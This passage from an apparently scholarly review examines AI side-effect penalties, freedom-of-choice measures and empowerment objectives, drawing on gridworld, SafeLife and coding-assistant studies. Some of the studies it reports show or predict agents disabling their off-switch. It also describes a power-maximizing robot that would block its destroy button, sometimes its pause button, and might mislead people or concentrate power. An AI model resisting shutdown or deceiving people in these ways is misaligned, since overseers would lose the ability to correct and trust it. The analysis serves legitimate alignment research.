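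The third world has a box between the agent and its goal. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Unreachability scored 0 with every baseline. Even after the push to the right, the agent is on the wrong side of the box and can't restore the exact starting arrangement, so both pushes carry the maximum penalty of 1 and the agent takes the shorter path. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation scored close to 1, since a box in a corner rules out many more arrangements than a box against a wall.

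### A hidden score

Krakovna and colleagues scored the agents in each world with a separate performance function, which stood for "the designer's true preferences". The agents never saw these scores, but the researchers also used them to tune the penalties. For each penalty in each world, they tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best score.

This is a fair way to compare penalties because each one is tested at its best. But it means that people who knew which behaviour they wanted chose one of the agent's most important numbers, even when its penalty was value-agnostic.

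How to interpret the results also depends on people's preferences. Suppose the diner is allergic to fish and hasn't noticed what is on the plate. The belt, the routes and the formulas stay the same, but the agent that knocks the sushi away should now score 1. The experiments show that a stepwise inaction baseline makes an agent let events take their course. People wanted that in the sushi world. In the vase world they wanted the agent to interfere, and they had specified this with the 50 points.

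It is also not always clear what doing nothing means. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road. If the agent did nothing at any moment, the car would crash and any coffee in it would spill, so the agent is not penalized for spilling the coffee itself. Following the road would be a better baseline, but such a baseline is hard to define without knowing the task.

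Filan raised another case with Turner on AXRP in 2021. An agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will now blow in and break a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the open door is already part of the normal course of events, so closing it counts as interference. People would want the agent to undo this effect of its own action, though they wouldn't want an agent that has cured cancer to undo the drop in the death rate. Turner said that the baseline doesn't distinguish people responding to what the agent did from the wind coming in, and that he didn't yet know of a cleaner way to separate the two.

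### A vase and a dial

Even after designers choose a baseline and count all states equally, they still have to decide what counts as a state. For example, a room might contain a vase, which is intact or broken, and a dial, which is off, low or high, giving six possible states. At the start, the vase is intact, the dial is off, and the robot can reach all six states.

If the robot breaks the vase, it loses the three states in which the vase is intact. With undiscounted relative reachability, the penalty is 3/6, or 0.50. If it jams the dial at off instead, it loses the four states in which the dial is low or high, for a larger penalty of 4/6, or 0.67.

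Now suppose the designers describe the same room differently. They record the vase as broken or in one of five places on the shelf, and the dial only as off or on. This gives twelve states. Breaking the vase loses ten of them and jamming the dial loses six, so breaking the vase counts as worse.

| What the designers record | States | Lost by breaking the vase | Lost by jamming the dial |
|---|---|---|---|
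| Vase intact or broken; dial off, low or high | 6 | 3 (0.50) | 4 (0.67) |
| Vase in one of five places or broken; dial off or on | 12 | 10 (0.83) | 6 (0.50) |

Nothing in the room has changed, and both descriptions are sensible. A robot that dusts the shelf needs to know where the vase is, and one that operates the heating needs to know the dial's setting.

Using random goals instead of states doesn't help. Suppose each goal gives every state a random reward between 0 and 1. A patient agent will go to the best state it can reach and stay there, and the best of *k* random numbers between 0 and 1 is on average *k*/(*k* + 1). With six states, the agent can expect a reward of 6/7 per step at first, 3/4 after breaking the vase and 2/3 after jamming the dial. The losses are about 0.11 for the vase and 0.19 for the dial. With twelve states, they are about 0.26 for the vase and 0.07 for the dial,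 so the order reverses here as well.

### Random goals in five small worlds

Still, random goals worked surprisingly well in practice. Turner and colleagues treated AI design as repeated correction, in which people give the agent a reward function, notice a mistake and fix it. That only works if the agent hasn't already wrecked something the corrected reward function would need, such as an expensive machine in a factory. The designers don't know the correct reward function in advance, so the researchers had the agent preserve its ability to pursue randomly drawn goals, hoping this would also preserve its ability to pursue the correct one.

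The researchers used five gridworlds. The agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a pacing person, disable its own off-switch, return a rescued vase to a conveyor belt, or stop a pallet on its way to someone. In most of the gridworlds, it earned 1 point for reaching a goal square. The researchers also kept a score hidden from the agent and subtracted 2 points from it if the agent did what they wanted it to avoid.

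By default, the penalty used 30 random goals. Turner and colleagues divided it by the agent's total ability to pursue those goals if it did nothing, so that the penalty's strength, λ, had a similar meaning in every world. Reaching the goal square ended the run, and with it the agent's ability to do anything else, so the net reward for finishing was 1 − λ. At their setting of λ = 0.67, the net reward is 0.33 and the agent finishes, but if λ is above 1, the agent never finishes.

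The full version of the method passed all five tests. An agent without a penalty jammed the crate into the corner, bumped into the person and disabled the off-switch. Relative reachability, run with the inaction baseline and counting only losses, failed the off-switch and rescued-vase tests. Being shut down removes an agent's options, so an agent penalized only for losing options isn't discouraged from disabling the switch. Turner's penalty also penalizes the agent for having more options than it would have had otherwise. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern in their own version of the off-switch test, but noted that penalizing gains can also discourage improvements people want. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass every test if it used their baseline and counted gains, which suggests that these two choices mattered more than whether the formula used states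 or goals.

Most strikingly, the penalty needed only five random goals, none of which had anything to do with crates or people in particular. The researchers argued that if success at one goal were unrelated to success at another, they would have had to draw an enormous number of goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects". Turner later explained this intuitively on AXRP, saying that an agent that dies can't pursue any goal, while one that gets faster can pursue most goals better. He said that in 2019 he had no formal explanation.

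### SafeLife

Because these worlds had only dozens of states, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread far. The agent earns points for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. Its reward doesn't depend on the green patterns that lie in between, and the side-effect score measures how much it has disturbed them.

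This time a single extra goal was enough. The agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained a small neural network to compress what it had seen on the screen into one number. The extra goal was to make that number high, and the researchers had not chosen it to relate to green cells.

| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
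| Build patterns, few green cells | somewhat higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |
| Build patterns near a source of random new cells | 111% | 39% |

This is the best evidence that a penalty can be useful with very little information about values. In the last task, the agent disturbed less than half as many green cells as an agent that pursued only points, and it still earned more points. A cruder penalty, which counted every cell that differed from its starting condition, protected green cells better in some of the tasks where little else moved. But an agent with that penalty usually earned no reward in the last task, because the world there kept changing by itself.

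The results were uneven, though. When the researchers replaced the trained network with an arbitrary formula applied to a blurred version of the screen, side effects fell by 48% in the last task but hardly at all when the agent had to remove red cells. They suggested that the network might supply useful structure. Using four or eight goals instead of one gave worse results, the opposite of the result in the small worlds, and they couldn't explain why. In a separate set of runs on the easiest task, the penalty left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%, and performance seemed to depend on which levels the computer happened to generate.

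### What the designers had already supplied

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) wanted a measure of side effects that fitted human intuition. Their measure, which they called "somewhat ad hoc", tracks how far green cells have moved or how many have appeared or vanished, compared with a world in which the agent did nothing. They kept this information from the agent. They considered it cheating to penalize the agent during training specifically for touching green cells, since a safe agent should avoid side effects without knowing what the test will measure.

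But they had also decided which things would be fragile. The green patterns often don't recover from a disturbance, while the yellow patterns produced by random sources grow back. Wainwright and Eckersley wanted a safe agent to disturb yellow patterns rather than green ones when it had the choice, and to work out for itself that changes to the green ones are harder to reverse. Because the designers made the valuable patterns in SafeLife hard to replace, a penalty on irreversible changes will protect them without any information about values.

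If the designers had scored the yellow patterns instead, or treated the green ones as weeds, the same agent with the same penalty would have behaved the same way and received a much worse score. The gridworlds also reflect their designers' values. Their states record crates, vases and people, but not scuff marks on the floor. A random goal can only be about things the designers included, and they included little that they didn't care about.

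Turner told AXRP that the comparison with inaction also gives the agent "a little bit of information", namely that doing nothing would preserve its ability to do the right thing. That holds for a robot in an empty room, but not for a driver on a winding road.

The experiments still give some reason to expect that a penalty could protect many of the things people care about in the real world without a list of them. Many of these things, including machinery, power supplies and human lives, are fragile and useful for a wide range of goals. The experiments give no reason to expect a penalty to protect the bath water in the bucket example, because the water is useful for almost nothing, even though it is precious to one person.

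### What has become of the penalties

By 2021, Turner was less excited about using impact penalties to make very powerful AI safe. He said on AXRP that even if designers could set exactly how much impact an AI may have, competing firms would keep raising the limit until one raised it too far. Since 2025, researchers have used these penalties mainly as one part of a larger design or as background to simpler methods.

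Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, used a penalty based on random goals in a gridworld inspired by a Chinese story, in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. When an empty vat stood in the agent's way, an agent with the penalty left 99.5% of vats intact. When a person was trapped inside, an agent without the penalty freed the person in 98.7% of attempts, but only because it smashed the vat on its way to the goal. Adding the penalty cut this to 0.3%, because the agent avoided breaking the vat and left the person inside.

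Tong and colleagues fixed this by adding a reward for improving the trapped person's situation, which they estimated by applying the same random goals from that person's position. Rescues rose to 99.8%, and the agent still spared vats with nobody inside. The researchers supplied the relative importance of a vat and a child by giving the person a separate term in the formula, since the random goals contained no information about it.

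*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses attainable utility preservation as the fourth of an agent's five objectives, which are in strict order of priority. The agent should defer to people, keep its off-switch working, tell the truth, avoid changing its ability to pursue a set of extra goals, and only then do its task. The weights are far enough apart that a gain on the task can never make up for a failure higher on the list. Nayebi proves that such an agent will wait for permission and leave the switch alone in a simple one-step game, and extends a weaker guarantee to longer interactions. The proofs don't depend on any particular choice of extra goals, so they don't determine which vases the penalty would protect. The agent has a separate objective for protecting the off-switch, which people definitely want to keep.

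Many agents are now language models that act through software tools, such as those for sending emails or deleting files. Some recent work on their side effects cites relative reachability as a forerunner, but has people label the tools instead of having the agent calculate what it can still reach. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, label each tool as pure calculation, reading, writing or destructive, and require the agent to ask before it does anything destructive. They separate writing from destructive tools "by consequence, not by mechanism", so they call sending an email destructive because the recipients have read it, even though it only adds a message to a mailbox.

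Such judgements are hard to make consistently, as Waghmare and Sufi (2026) found in *Can You Undo It?* when they sorted 536 tools into five classes of reversibility. Sufi then reviewed a sample with the help of an AI. Of the 148 resulting ratings, only 75 matched the draft labels, while 67 were more cautious and 6 less. The differences came partly from assumptions about whether anyone outside had seen the result and who could repair it. Some of the suggested ratings were also mistaken about what a tool does, and one overlooked a browser tool's option to save its output to a file. Because Sufi's review was not an independent test, the match rate doesn't show how accurate the draft labels are.

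Waghmare and Sufi ran into the sushi problem again. Suppose an agent edits a file, a colleague then adds a paragraph, and the agent undoes its edit by restoring the saved copy. This returns the file to its original state but deletes the colleague's paragraph. A method that merged the two sets of changes kept the new paragraph when the edits didn't overlap, and left someone to resolve the conflict when they did.

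*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) judges side effects by what the user authorized rather than by a neutral measure. An unauthorized side effect, such as a message to the wrong recipient, counts as damage. Eleven leading language models made 2,211 attempts at email, calendar and ticket tasks, and 15.2% of the attempts caused damage. The rate rose to 38.8% when the instructions were ambiguous and the model had to work out what the user would have wanted.

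### Learned weights

Krakovna and colleagues had already suggested a way to bring people's preferences into their formula at the end of the 2018 paper. Because people often care much more about being able to reach some states than others, they wrote, designers could replace the equal weights with a separate weight for each state. An AI could learn these weights from human feedback.

In the room with the vase and the dial, this would solve the problem of the two descriptions. Suppose people give a total weight of 0.8 to the states in which the vase is intact, and 0.3 to the states in which the dial is low or high. (The totals can add up to more than 1 because some states belong to both groups.) The penalty is then 0.8 for breaking the vase and 0.3 for jamming the dial. These penalties stay the same if the designers later record five places for the vase and divide the weight of each old state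 among the new states that replace it, or if they merge "low" and "high" into "on" and add the weights together.

People would have to say how much they would mind losing the vase or the dial, which is far less than a full account of what they want from a household robot. But they can't give a weight to each of SafeLife's billions of states, let alone to those of a real house. The AI would have to learn from a few judgements and extend them to losses that nobody had asked about.

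## Which options count: measuring a person's power to reach goals

Turner wanted to stop AI from taking away people's power, but the penalties that he and Krakovna tested measure only what the AI itself can still do. A more direct approach is to measure what people can do and have the AI protect or increase it. This aim seems neutral because a person can have a choice without anyone knowing what she will choose. But the AI needs to measure how much choice she has, and economists and philosophers were arguing about how to do that long before AI researchers were.

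### Counting the options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990) wanted to rank menus, which are sets of options from which a person can pick one, by how much freedom of choice they offer. They made three assumptions:

- All menus with a single option are equal, since none of them offers a choice.
- A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of those two.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

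The only ranking that fits all three counts the options. Suppose someone can travel home in several ways. A menu with only the train ranks equal to a menu with only the bus. Adding walking to both keeps them equal, so train-or-walk ranks equal to bus-or-walk. By the same reasoning, bus-or-walk ranks equal to bus-or-taxi, and so every menu of two options ranks equal to every other. A second option always adds freedom, so a third or a fourth does too.

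Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the counting principle "naive". The economist Amartya Sen rejected the assumption that all one-option menus offer equal freedom. In his example, a person wants to walk home from the office. She has less freedom, in any sense that matters to her, if she may only hop home on one leg than if she may only walk.

The theorem's result depends mainly on that assumption. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) kept it and weakened the other two, for example by requiring only that a second option never reduces freedom. The possible rankings then count the options, count them up to some ceiling, or treat all menus as equal. Foster thinks counting is reasonable if nothing is known about the quality of the options. But people's preferences are usually available, and then anyone who ignores them has to explain why.

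The philosopher Charles Taylor made a related objection in *What's wrong with negative liberty* (2012), an essay first published in 1979. Taylor compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion. London probably had more traffic lights per head than Tirana, and traffic lights stop people far more often than most people go to worship. Counting the acts each country prevents might therefore suggest that Albania was freer. Taylor thought this absurd, because practising a religion matters to people in a way that driving through a junction without stopping does not.

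Sen and Taylor both object to weighting all options equally. Counting options also requires someone to decide how finely to divide them, such as whether a red bus and a blue bus are one option or two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* lists this among the unsolved problems of measuring overall freedom. Some philosophers, including Ronald Dworkin and the later John Rawls, avoid the problem by not treating freedom as a quantity. They take "equal liberty" to refer to a list of particular liberties, which they choose on the basis of other values.

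Garnett (2016), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, defends counting opportunities as the best way for a liberal state to avoid taking sides between its citizens, and rejects the objection that dividing opportunities into countable units requires a partisan point of view. Even if Garnett is right, a division might be non-partisan only because all the citizens share it, in which case an AI would still have to learn it from them.

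Foster also describes measures that use different amounts of information about preferences. Suppose Jill, a new graduate, is choosing a career. If she is certain to prefer civil engineering to everything else, a menu of jobs is worth only as much to her as the best job on it. If she might come to prefer either engineering or teaching, a menu with both offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them. A third job adds nothing if she would always like one of those two at least as much. If no preferences can be ruled out, every job counts, and one version of the measure becomes Pattanaik and Xu's simple count.

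### Control measured in bits

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of control that doesn't depend on what the control is for. They noticed that sugar is good for a bacterium, and money for a person, partly because having more of it gives them more options. Similarly, players of the board game Othello do better on average in positions that leave them more possible moves.

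Their measure treats an agent's actions as a message that it sends into the world, and what it senses afterwards as the message that comes back. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is the agent's next few actions and *S* is what its sensors read afterwards. *I* is the mutual information, the number of bits that the reading reveals about the actions, and the agent's empowerment is the highest value of *I* across all ways of choosing the actions. Suppose a person has four buttons, each of which turns a wall a different colour. The colour reveals which button she pressed, so she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If two of the buttons turn the wall the same blue, only three results are possible, and she has log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If the buttons do nothing, she has zero bits.

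Klyubin and colleagues saw that they had to decide which results count as different, and they chose to count only differences the agent perceives. Turning a page with the left hand or the right leaves the same page showing, but the person sees and feels a different hand move, so the choice of hand is worth 1 bit. A person's ability to make one particular neuron fire is worth nothing if she never notices the result.

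Klyubin and colleagues used this convention to study how senses and limbs evolve together, and it is sensible for that purpose. It works less well as a measure of human freedom because it gives the choice of hand as much weight as a choice between two careers.

### A robot that doesn't know what people want

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count the goals a person could reach instead of the results she could perceive. They explore the hypothesis that an AI can be both safe and useful without knowing or guessing what anyone wants. Their evidence is a set of proofs about small imagined situations. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) used measures of the same kind in a gridworld experiment and reached similar conclusions about how such an AI would behave.

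The robot has a model of how the world changes, a set of goals a person might have, and a model of how a person would act given each goal. A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what she wants. For example, the goal "the wall is blue" contains every state with a blue wall, whatever else is true.

For each goal *g*, the robot computes the person's goal-attainment capability *C*. *C* is 1 if she has already reached the goal and 0 if she never can. Otherwise, it is her expected capability at the next step, multiplied by a number γ slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99 and she has an 80% chance of reaching the goal in exactly ten steps, and otherwise never reaches it, her capability is 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.72. The robot bases these chances on how she would actually act, including her mistakes and her expectations about other people, so an unlocked door adds little to her capability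 if she believes it is locked.

Her power is then

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)²

where the sum runs over every goal in the goal set. If she can reach any of *k* goals for certain and none of the others, she has log₂ *k* bits. Squaring the capabilities rewards reliability. Two goals that she can reach for certain give her 1 bit, but two goals with an even chance each give 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which is −1 bit. The logarithm lets power add up across unconnected parts of life, so a free choice among four wall colours and a free choice among eight kinds of music are worth 2 + 3 = 5 bits together.

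Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from a list of axioms that allow any exponent above 1, and they recommend 2 on other grounds. One axiom, neutrality, requires a person's power to depend only on how many goals she can reach and how surely, not on which goals they are. Under this axiom, a woman's power stays the same if she loses the ability to leave her country and gains an equally sure ability to have a blue wall. Neutrality plays much the same role as Pattanaik and Xu's assumption that all single options are equal.

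### Four colours and seven countries

Suppose a person can paint her wall any of four colours, and can either stay in her country or leave it. The choice of colour counts as 2 bits and the choice about the country as 1. If a robot that maximises this number could preserve only one of these choices, it would preserve the choice of colour and let her lose the option to leave.

If the designers replace "leave" with seven goals, one for each country she could move to, then staying makes eight goals, or 3 bits, and the robot keeps the border open. If they then list sixteen shades of paint instead of four colours, the paint goals come to 4 bits and the robot goes back to closing the border.

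| Goals on the list | Choice of paint | Choice of country | What the robot keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four colours; stay or leave | 2 bits | 1 bit | The paint |
| Four colours; stay or move to one of seven countries | 2 bits | 3 bits | The open border |
| Sixteen shades; stay or move to one of seven countries | 4 bits | 3 bits | The paint |

Her situation is the same in every row. All three lists are accurate, and nothing in the formula makes one better than another. The list also determines which losses the robot can detect. If six of the seven countries stop admitting her, her choice falls from 3 bits to 1 on the longer list. If the list contains only "stay" and "leave", her measured choice does not change, because she can still leave.

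Most people would give up the paint in all three cases because of what a person can escape from or find by leaving. The number of destinations is at best a rough sign of that.

### Whose last choice the robot protects

A robot that deals with many people also has to compare their power. Heitzig and Potham combine the individual scores as follows:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

The sum runs over people, and ξ is a positive number that the designers choose. With ξ = 1, a person with no power adds 1 to the sum, a person with 1 bit adds a half, and a person with 2 bits adds a quarter. A smaller sum means more power overall, so the robot gains most by helping the people with the least power.

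The parameter ξ determines when the robot may sacrifice one person's last bit of choice to benefit others. Suppose everyone has 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham prove that if one person drops to zero, no gain to *k* other people can make up for it if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. Setting ξ = 1 therefore protects her against one other person but not two. With two people, the sum starts at ½ + ½ = 1. If she drops to zero, she adds 1 by herself, so the sum ends above 1 however powerful the other person becomes. With three people, the sum starts at 1.5. If she drops to zero while the others rise to 3 bits, it falls to 1.25, which the robot counts as an improvement. To protect one person's last bit against any benefit to eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33.

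The robot then adds up the results over future moments and averages over what might happen. This introduces further parameters, and Heitzig and Potham call six of them normative:

| Parameter | What a higher value does |
|---|---|
| γ for people | Gives more credit for goals that take a long time to reach |
| ζ, the exponent on capability (2 above) | Favours a few reliable options over many uncertain ones |
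| ξ | Protects the people with least power more strongly |
| γ for the robot | Gives more weight to people's power in the distant future |
| η | Favours steady power over power that rises and falls |
| ρ | Makes the robot more averse to uncertainty about people's future power |

Another setting controls how strictly the robot picks the action with the highest score. Heitzig and Potham advise against the strictest setting because the measure will "almost certainly" miss some important aspects of power.

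They acknowledge that such strong protection for the powerless may seem extreme, and defend it with the idea that individuals have certain minimal rights. Designers could disagree about any of these numbers, but together they form a very short specification of values. It covers fairness, patience and risk, but not what people want from their lives.

The goal set is harder to supply, and the robot's protection of a person's last bit of power depends on it. Someone who may choose between two wall colours but may never leave has 1 bit of power, as does someone who may choose whether to leave but has no say over her walls, so the robot protects both choices equally strongly.

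### What the robot would do

Heitzig and Potham work out what their robot would do in several simple situations, and much of it is what people would want from an assistant. For example, it would limit the number of options it offers, because people choose badly from long menus. In one of their models, a person with a certain level of carefulness picks the option she wants about 60% of the time from a menu of six, which is the best size for her, but only 28% of the time from a menu of twenty. A robot that maximized Klyubin's empowerment would keep adding options.

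The robot would also ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and a delay of one step reduces the value of reaching her goal by 1%. Her capability is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks her to confirm first, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so the robot asks once. It eventually obeys, since otherwise she couldn't reach the goal. It would also make binding promises about its own behaviour, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

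The results are less reassuring about switching the robot off. In one example, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. It disables the destroy button if there is a significant chance that she would press it, because she would then lose the robot's help for good. It leaves the pause button working only if it expects her to press that button less than about one time in eleven.

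Neutrality explains part of this result. A working pause button gives the person one more two-way choice, so it adds 1 bit, while each pause takes away 10 of her bits for as long as it lasts. The ability to stop a powerful machine counts for no more than a choice between two wall colours, and enough help with other things outweighs it. Nayebi's design avoids this by giving the off-switch its own objective, ranked above the task.

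Heitzig and Potham expect other unwelcome behaviour, though they haven't analysed it formally. The robot might mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them cooperate. It might do research that only it could understand, and so gain more power than the people it was helping. It might also take power from some people to give to others. They doubt that all of this is undesirable, since the robot would do it only when it increased people's total power. But that total is calculated with the same measure, so it can't show whether people have lost something the measure leaves out.

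### Where the goal set comes from

Heitzig and Potham require every possible state to belong to at least one goal. This prevents designers from leaving out a whole area of life, but it doesn't determine how finely they should divide each area. If the seven countries are the only ones she could move to, "stay" and "leave" cover every possibility, and so do "stay" and a separate goal for each country. A single goal that contains every possible state would also satisfy the requirement, and everyone would then have 0 bits of power whatever the robot did.

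They suggest that designers could take the goals from large language models, which have already learned how people describe situations and what people tend to want. The robot would then need mostly statistical data about human goals, and nothing about any particular person's. This has a practical advantage, since a robot that never guesses what a person wants can't harm her by acting on a wrong guess. But statistics about what people commonly want are still information about human values.

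Such statistics may also give the wrong weights. People draw finer distinctions where they need them most, which isn't always where the stakes are highest. Paint companies sell thousands of named shades, while the world has about two hundred countries, so a goal set that followed the vocabulary would give the choice of paint more weight than the choice of where to live.

They also propose treating every state of the world model as a goal, which avoids choosing a goal set and makes the power formula easier to compute. But the number of goals then depends on how finely the model divides the world, and as the example of the vase and the dial showed, two sensible descriptions of one room can rank the same losses differently.

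Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a separate goal set can distort the measure when it lists some goals in many more variations than others, and that someone could manipulate it. They also warn that a badly chosen goal set or level of detail could lead to "wishful thinking", in which the robot relies on a convenient but inaccurate picture of people's power. They call for independent researchers to look for such failures in the whole approach.

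They also describe a compromise, in which the robot starts out ignorant of people's goals and gradually learns them from their behaviour. It would weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it, instead of adding up all the goals equally. This would solve the problem of the seven countries. If there is a 10% chance that she wants to leave, the seven destinations share that 10%, so dividing "leave" into more goals no longer changes the total.

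But how likely someone is to want a thing is different from how much it matters to her. With those weights, closing the border reduces the sum from 1 to 0.9, a loss of about 0.15 bits. If she is equally likely to want any of the four wall colours, she loses 2 bits when her landlord insists on one of them. The robot would again let the border close to preserve her choice of colour. To prevent that, its designers would have to tell it how much people care about each goal.

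## Whose options count: a coding assistant and a bystander

Heitzig and Potham worked out mostly on paper what their robot would do. Other researchers have trained assistants to increase a person's control without first inferring what that person wants. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write only the predictable parts of a program and leave the rest to the programmer. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained an assistant to help one person while a second person moved around the same small grid.

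### Control as a person actually uses it

Both experiments build on a variant of Klyubin's empowerment. Empowerment is the most information a person's actions could carry about what happens next. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) introduced the variant, effective empowerment, which is the information a person's actions carry when she behaves as usual. An assistant can estimate it by watching her, which is easier than searching through everything she might do.

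The two measures can differ a lot. The person with four buttons for four wall colours has 2 bits of empowerment, however she uses them. If she presses all four equally often, her effective empowerment is also 2 bits. If she uses only two of them, equally often, it is 1 bit. If she loves blue and always presses the blue button, it is zero, even though she gets what she wants every time.

The reference policy is the behaviour that the calculation assumes. Yang's assistant doesn't know how its user behaves, so the researchers calculate her effective empowerment as if she moved at random. They call the result a lower bound on her true effective empowerment, but it is a lower bound only on Klyubin's maximum. For the woman who always presses blue, assuming random presses gives 2 bits, although her true effective empowerment is zero.

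*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example that shows what depends on the reference policy. A person has one of four goals and three moves in which to reach it. The assistant can let her reach any of the four, or it can block them all and give her a board of seven switches that none of her goals requires. With the board, each move has eight possible results (she flips one of the switches or none), so she has 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. With the goals open, she has only log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits, because there are thirteen possible histories (she reaches one of four goals on one of three moves, or reaches none). An assistant that maximizes empowerment therefore blocks her goals and gives her the switches.

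Effective empowerment gives the right answer if the assistant knows how she behaves. She never touches the switches when pursuing her goals, so the board is worth 0 bits and the open goals are worth 2. But her behavior is evidence of what she wants, so the assistant is now using information about her values. If it instead assumes she moves at random, it prefers the switches again.

Bits also don't measure whether a person gets the result she wanted. In another example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, one control panel gives a person what she wants 90% of the time, and a second panel swaps the two possible results, so she never gets it. In both cases, the outcomes carry 0.9 bits of information about her goal.

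Myers and colleagues proved a link between effective empowerment and what people want. If the assistant looks far enough ahead, a high score guarantees the person at least a certain reward, averaged over all the reward functions she might have. They assume these functions are spread evenly over the states of the world. This again weights all states equally, and real people's wishes aren't spread like that. The researchers give the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to far fewer places on holiday. Nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children to protect their travel options.

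### Stopping where the text becomes unpredictable

Coding assistants often write too much code. A programmer accepts a long suggestion, finds that one part is based on a wrong assumption, and spends time fixing it. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the routine code and stop when it reached a real decision.

To make training examples, the researchers cut a finished program at a random point and had a language model estimate how likely each following token (a word or piece of a word) was. They multiplied these probabilities together and kept the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above 2^(−η), where η is a number they choose. They then trained the assistant to produce that continuation and stop.

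Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4. Their running product falls from 0.95 to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.32. If η is 0.32, the cut-off is about 0.80, so the training example ends after the third token. If η is 4, the cut-off is 1/16, or about 0.06, and the example continues past the fourth.

The link to empowerment is an inequality:

*I*(next token; future text) ≤ *H*(next token)

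The left side of the inequality is the programmer's effective empowerment when she writes the next token, and *H* is entropy, the token's unpredictability in bits. If the token is easy to predict, writing it gives her almost no control over the program, so the assistant may as well write it for her. Ellis and colleagues estimate *H* from the one token that appears in the program, a method they admit is rough. The inequality also sets only an upper limit on her empowerment, so an unpredictable token may still give her little control.

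### The user study and the benchmark

Eighteen programmers each worked on one of two small problems, such as simulating a player walking around a grid with some lava squares. They had 25 minutes without help and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. One had the new training, and the other had no extra training and could suggest up to 20 tokens at a time.

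| | Trained to stop | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per programmer | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the eighteen programmers said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. The programmers may have preferred it only because it interrupted them less and wrote less. The study can't rule this out, because it didn't include an assistant that stopped equally early but at arbitrary places.

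The benchmark tests did include assistants trained to stop after 10 or 20 tokens, regardless of where in the code that fell. A larger language model played the programmer on 554 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. It accepted or rejected each suggestion, then added up to 10 tokens of its own. The scores below are the share of problems for which the finished program passed every test. Gemma is Google's open model and Qwen is Alibaba's.

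| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Trained to stop at unpredictable text | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

So where an assistant stops matters as well as how soon, though the lead in the fifth row is within the margin of error. The paper's summary reports an average gain of 192% over a fine-tuned alternative. In the detailed results, only one combination of models comes close to that gain over the 20-token version, and another gains just 31%.

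These results are good evidence that the assistant helps people finish a task. They are weaker evidence that it leaves people the choices that matter to them, because a competition problem already specifies what the program must do. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that real-world code is often quite different.

### Where the judgement comes from

Nobody tells the assistant what the programmer wants to build, so something else has to determine which parts of a program are worth her time, in this case a language model's estimate of what usually comes next. For this estimate, Ellis and colleagues used the assistant model before its extra training and gave it only the code so far, not the problem the code was meant to solve. The training programs also came from a model rather than from people. For the main tests, Gemma generated one attempted solution to each of 4,138 problems from Codeforces,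 a programming competition site.

The assistant's estimate of what is obvious therefore comes from the human code that such models learn from. The researchers got this knowledge of human habits with very little effort, since nobody had to write it down or label anything. The assistant's reliance on it supports the dependence claim. But an assistant with this knowledge is useful without having anything like a full account of what programmers value, which counts against the equivalence claim.

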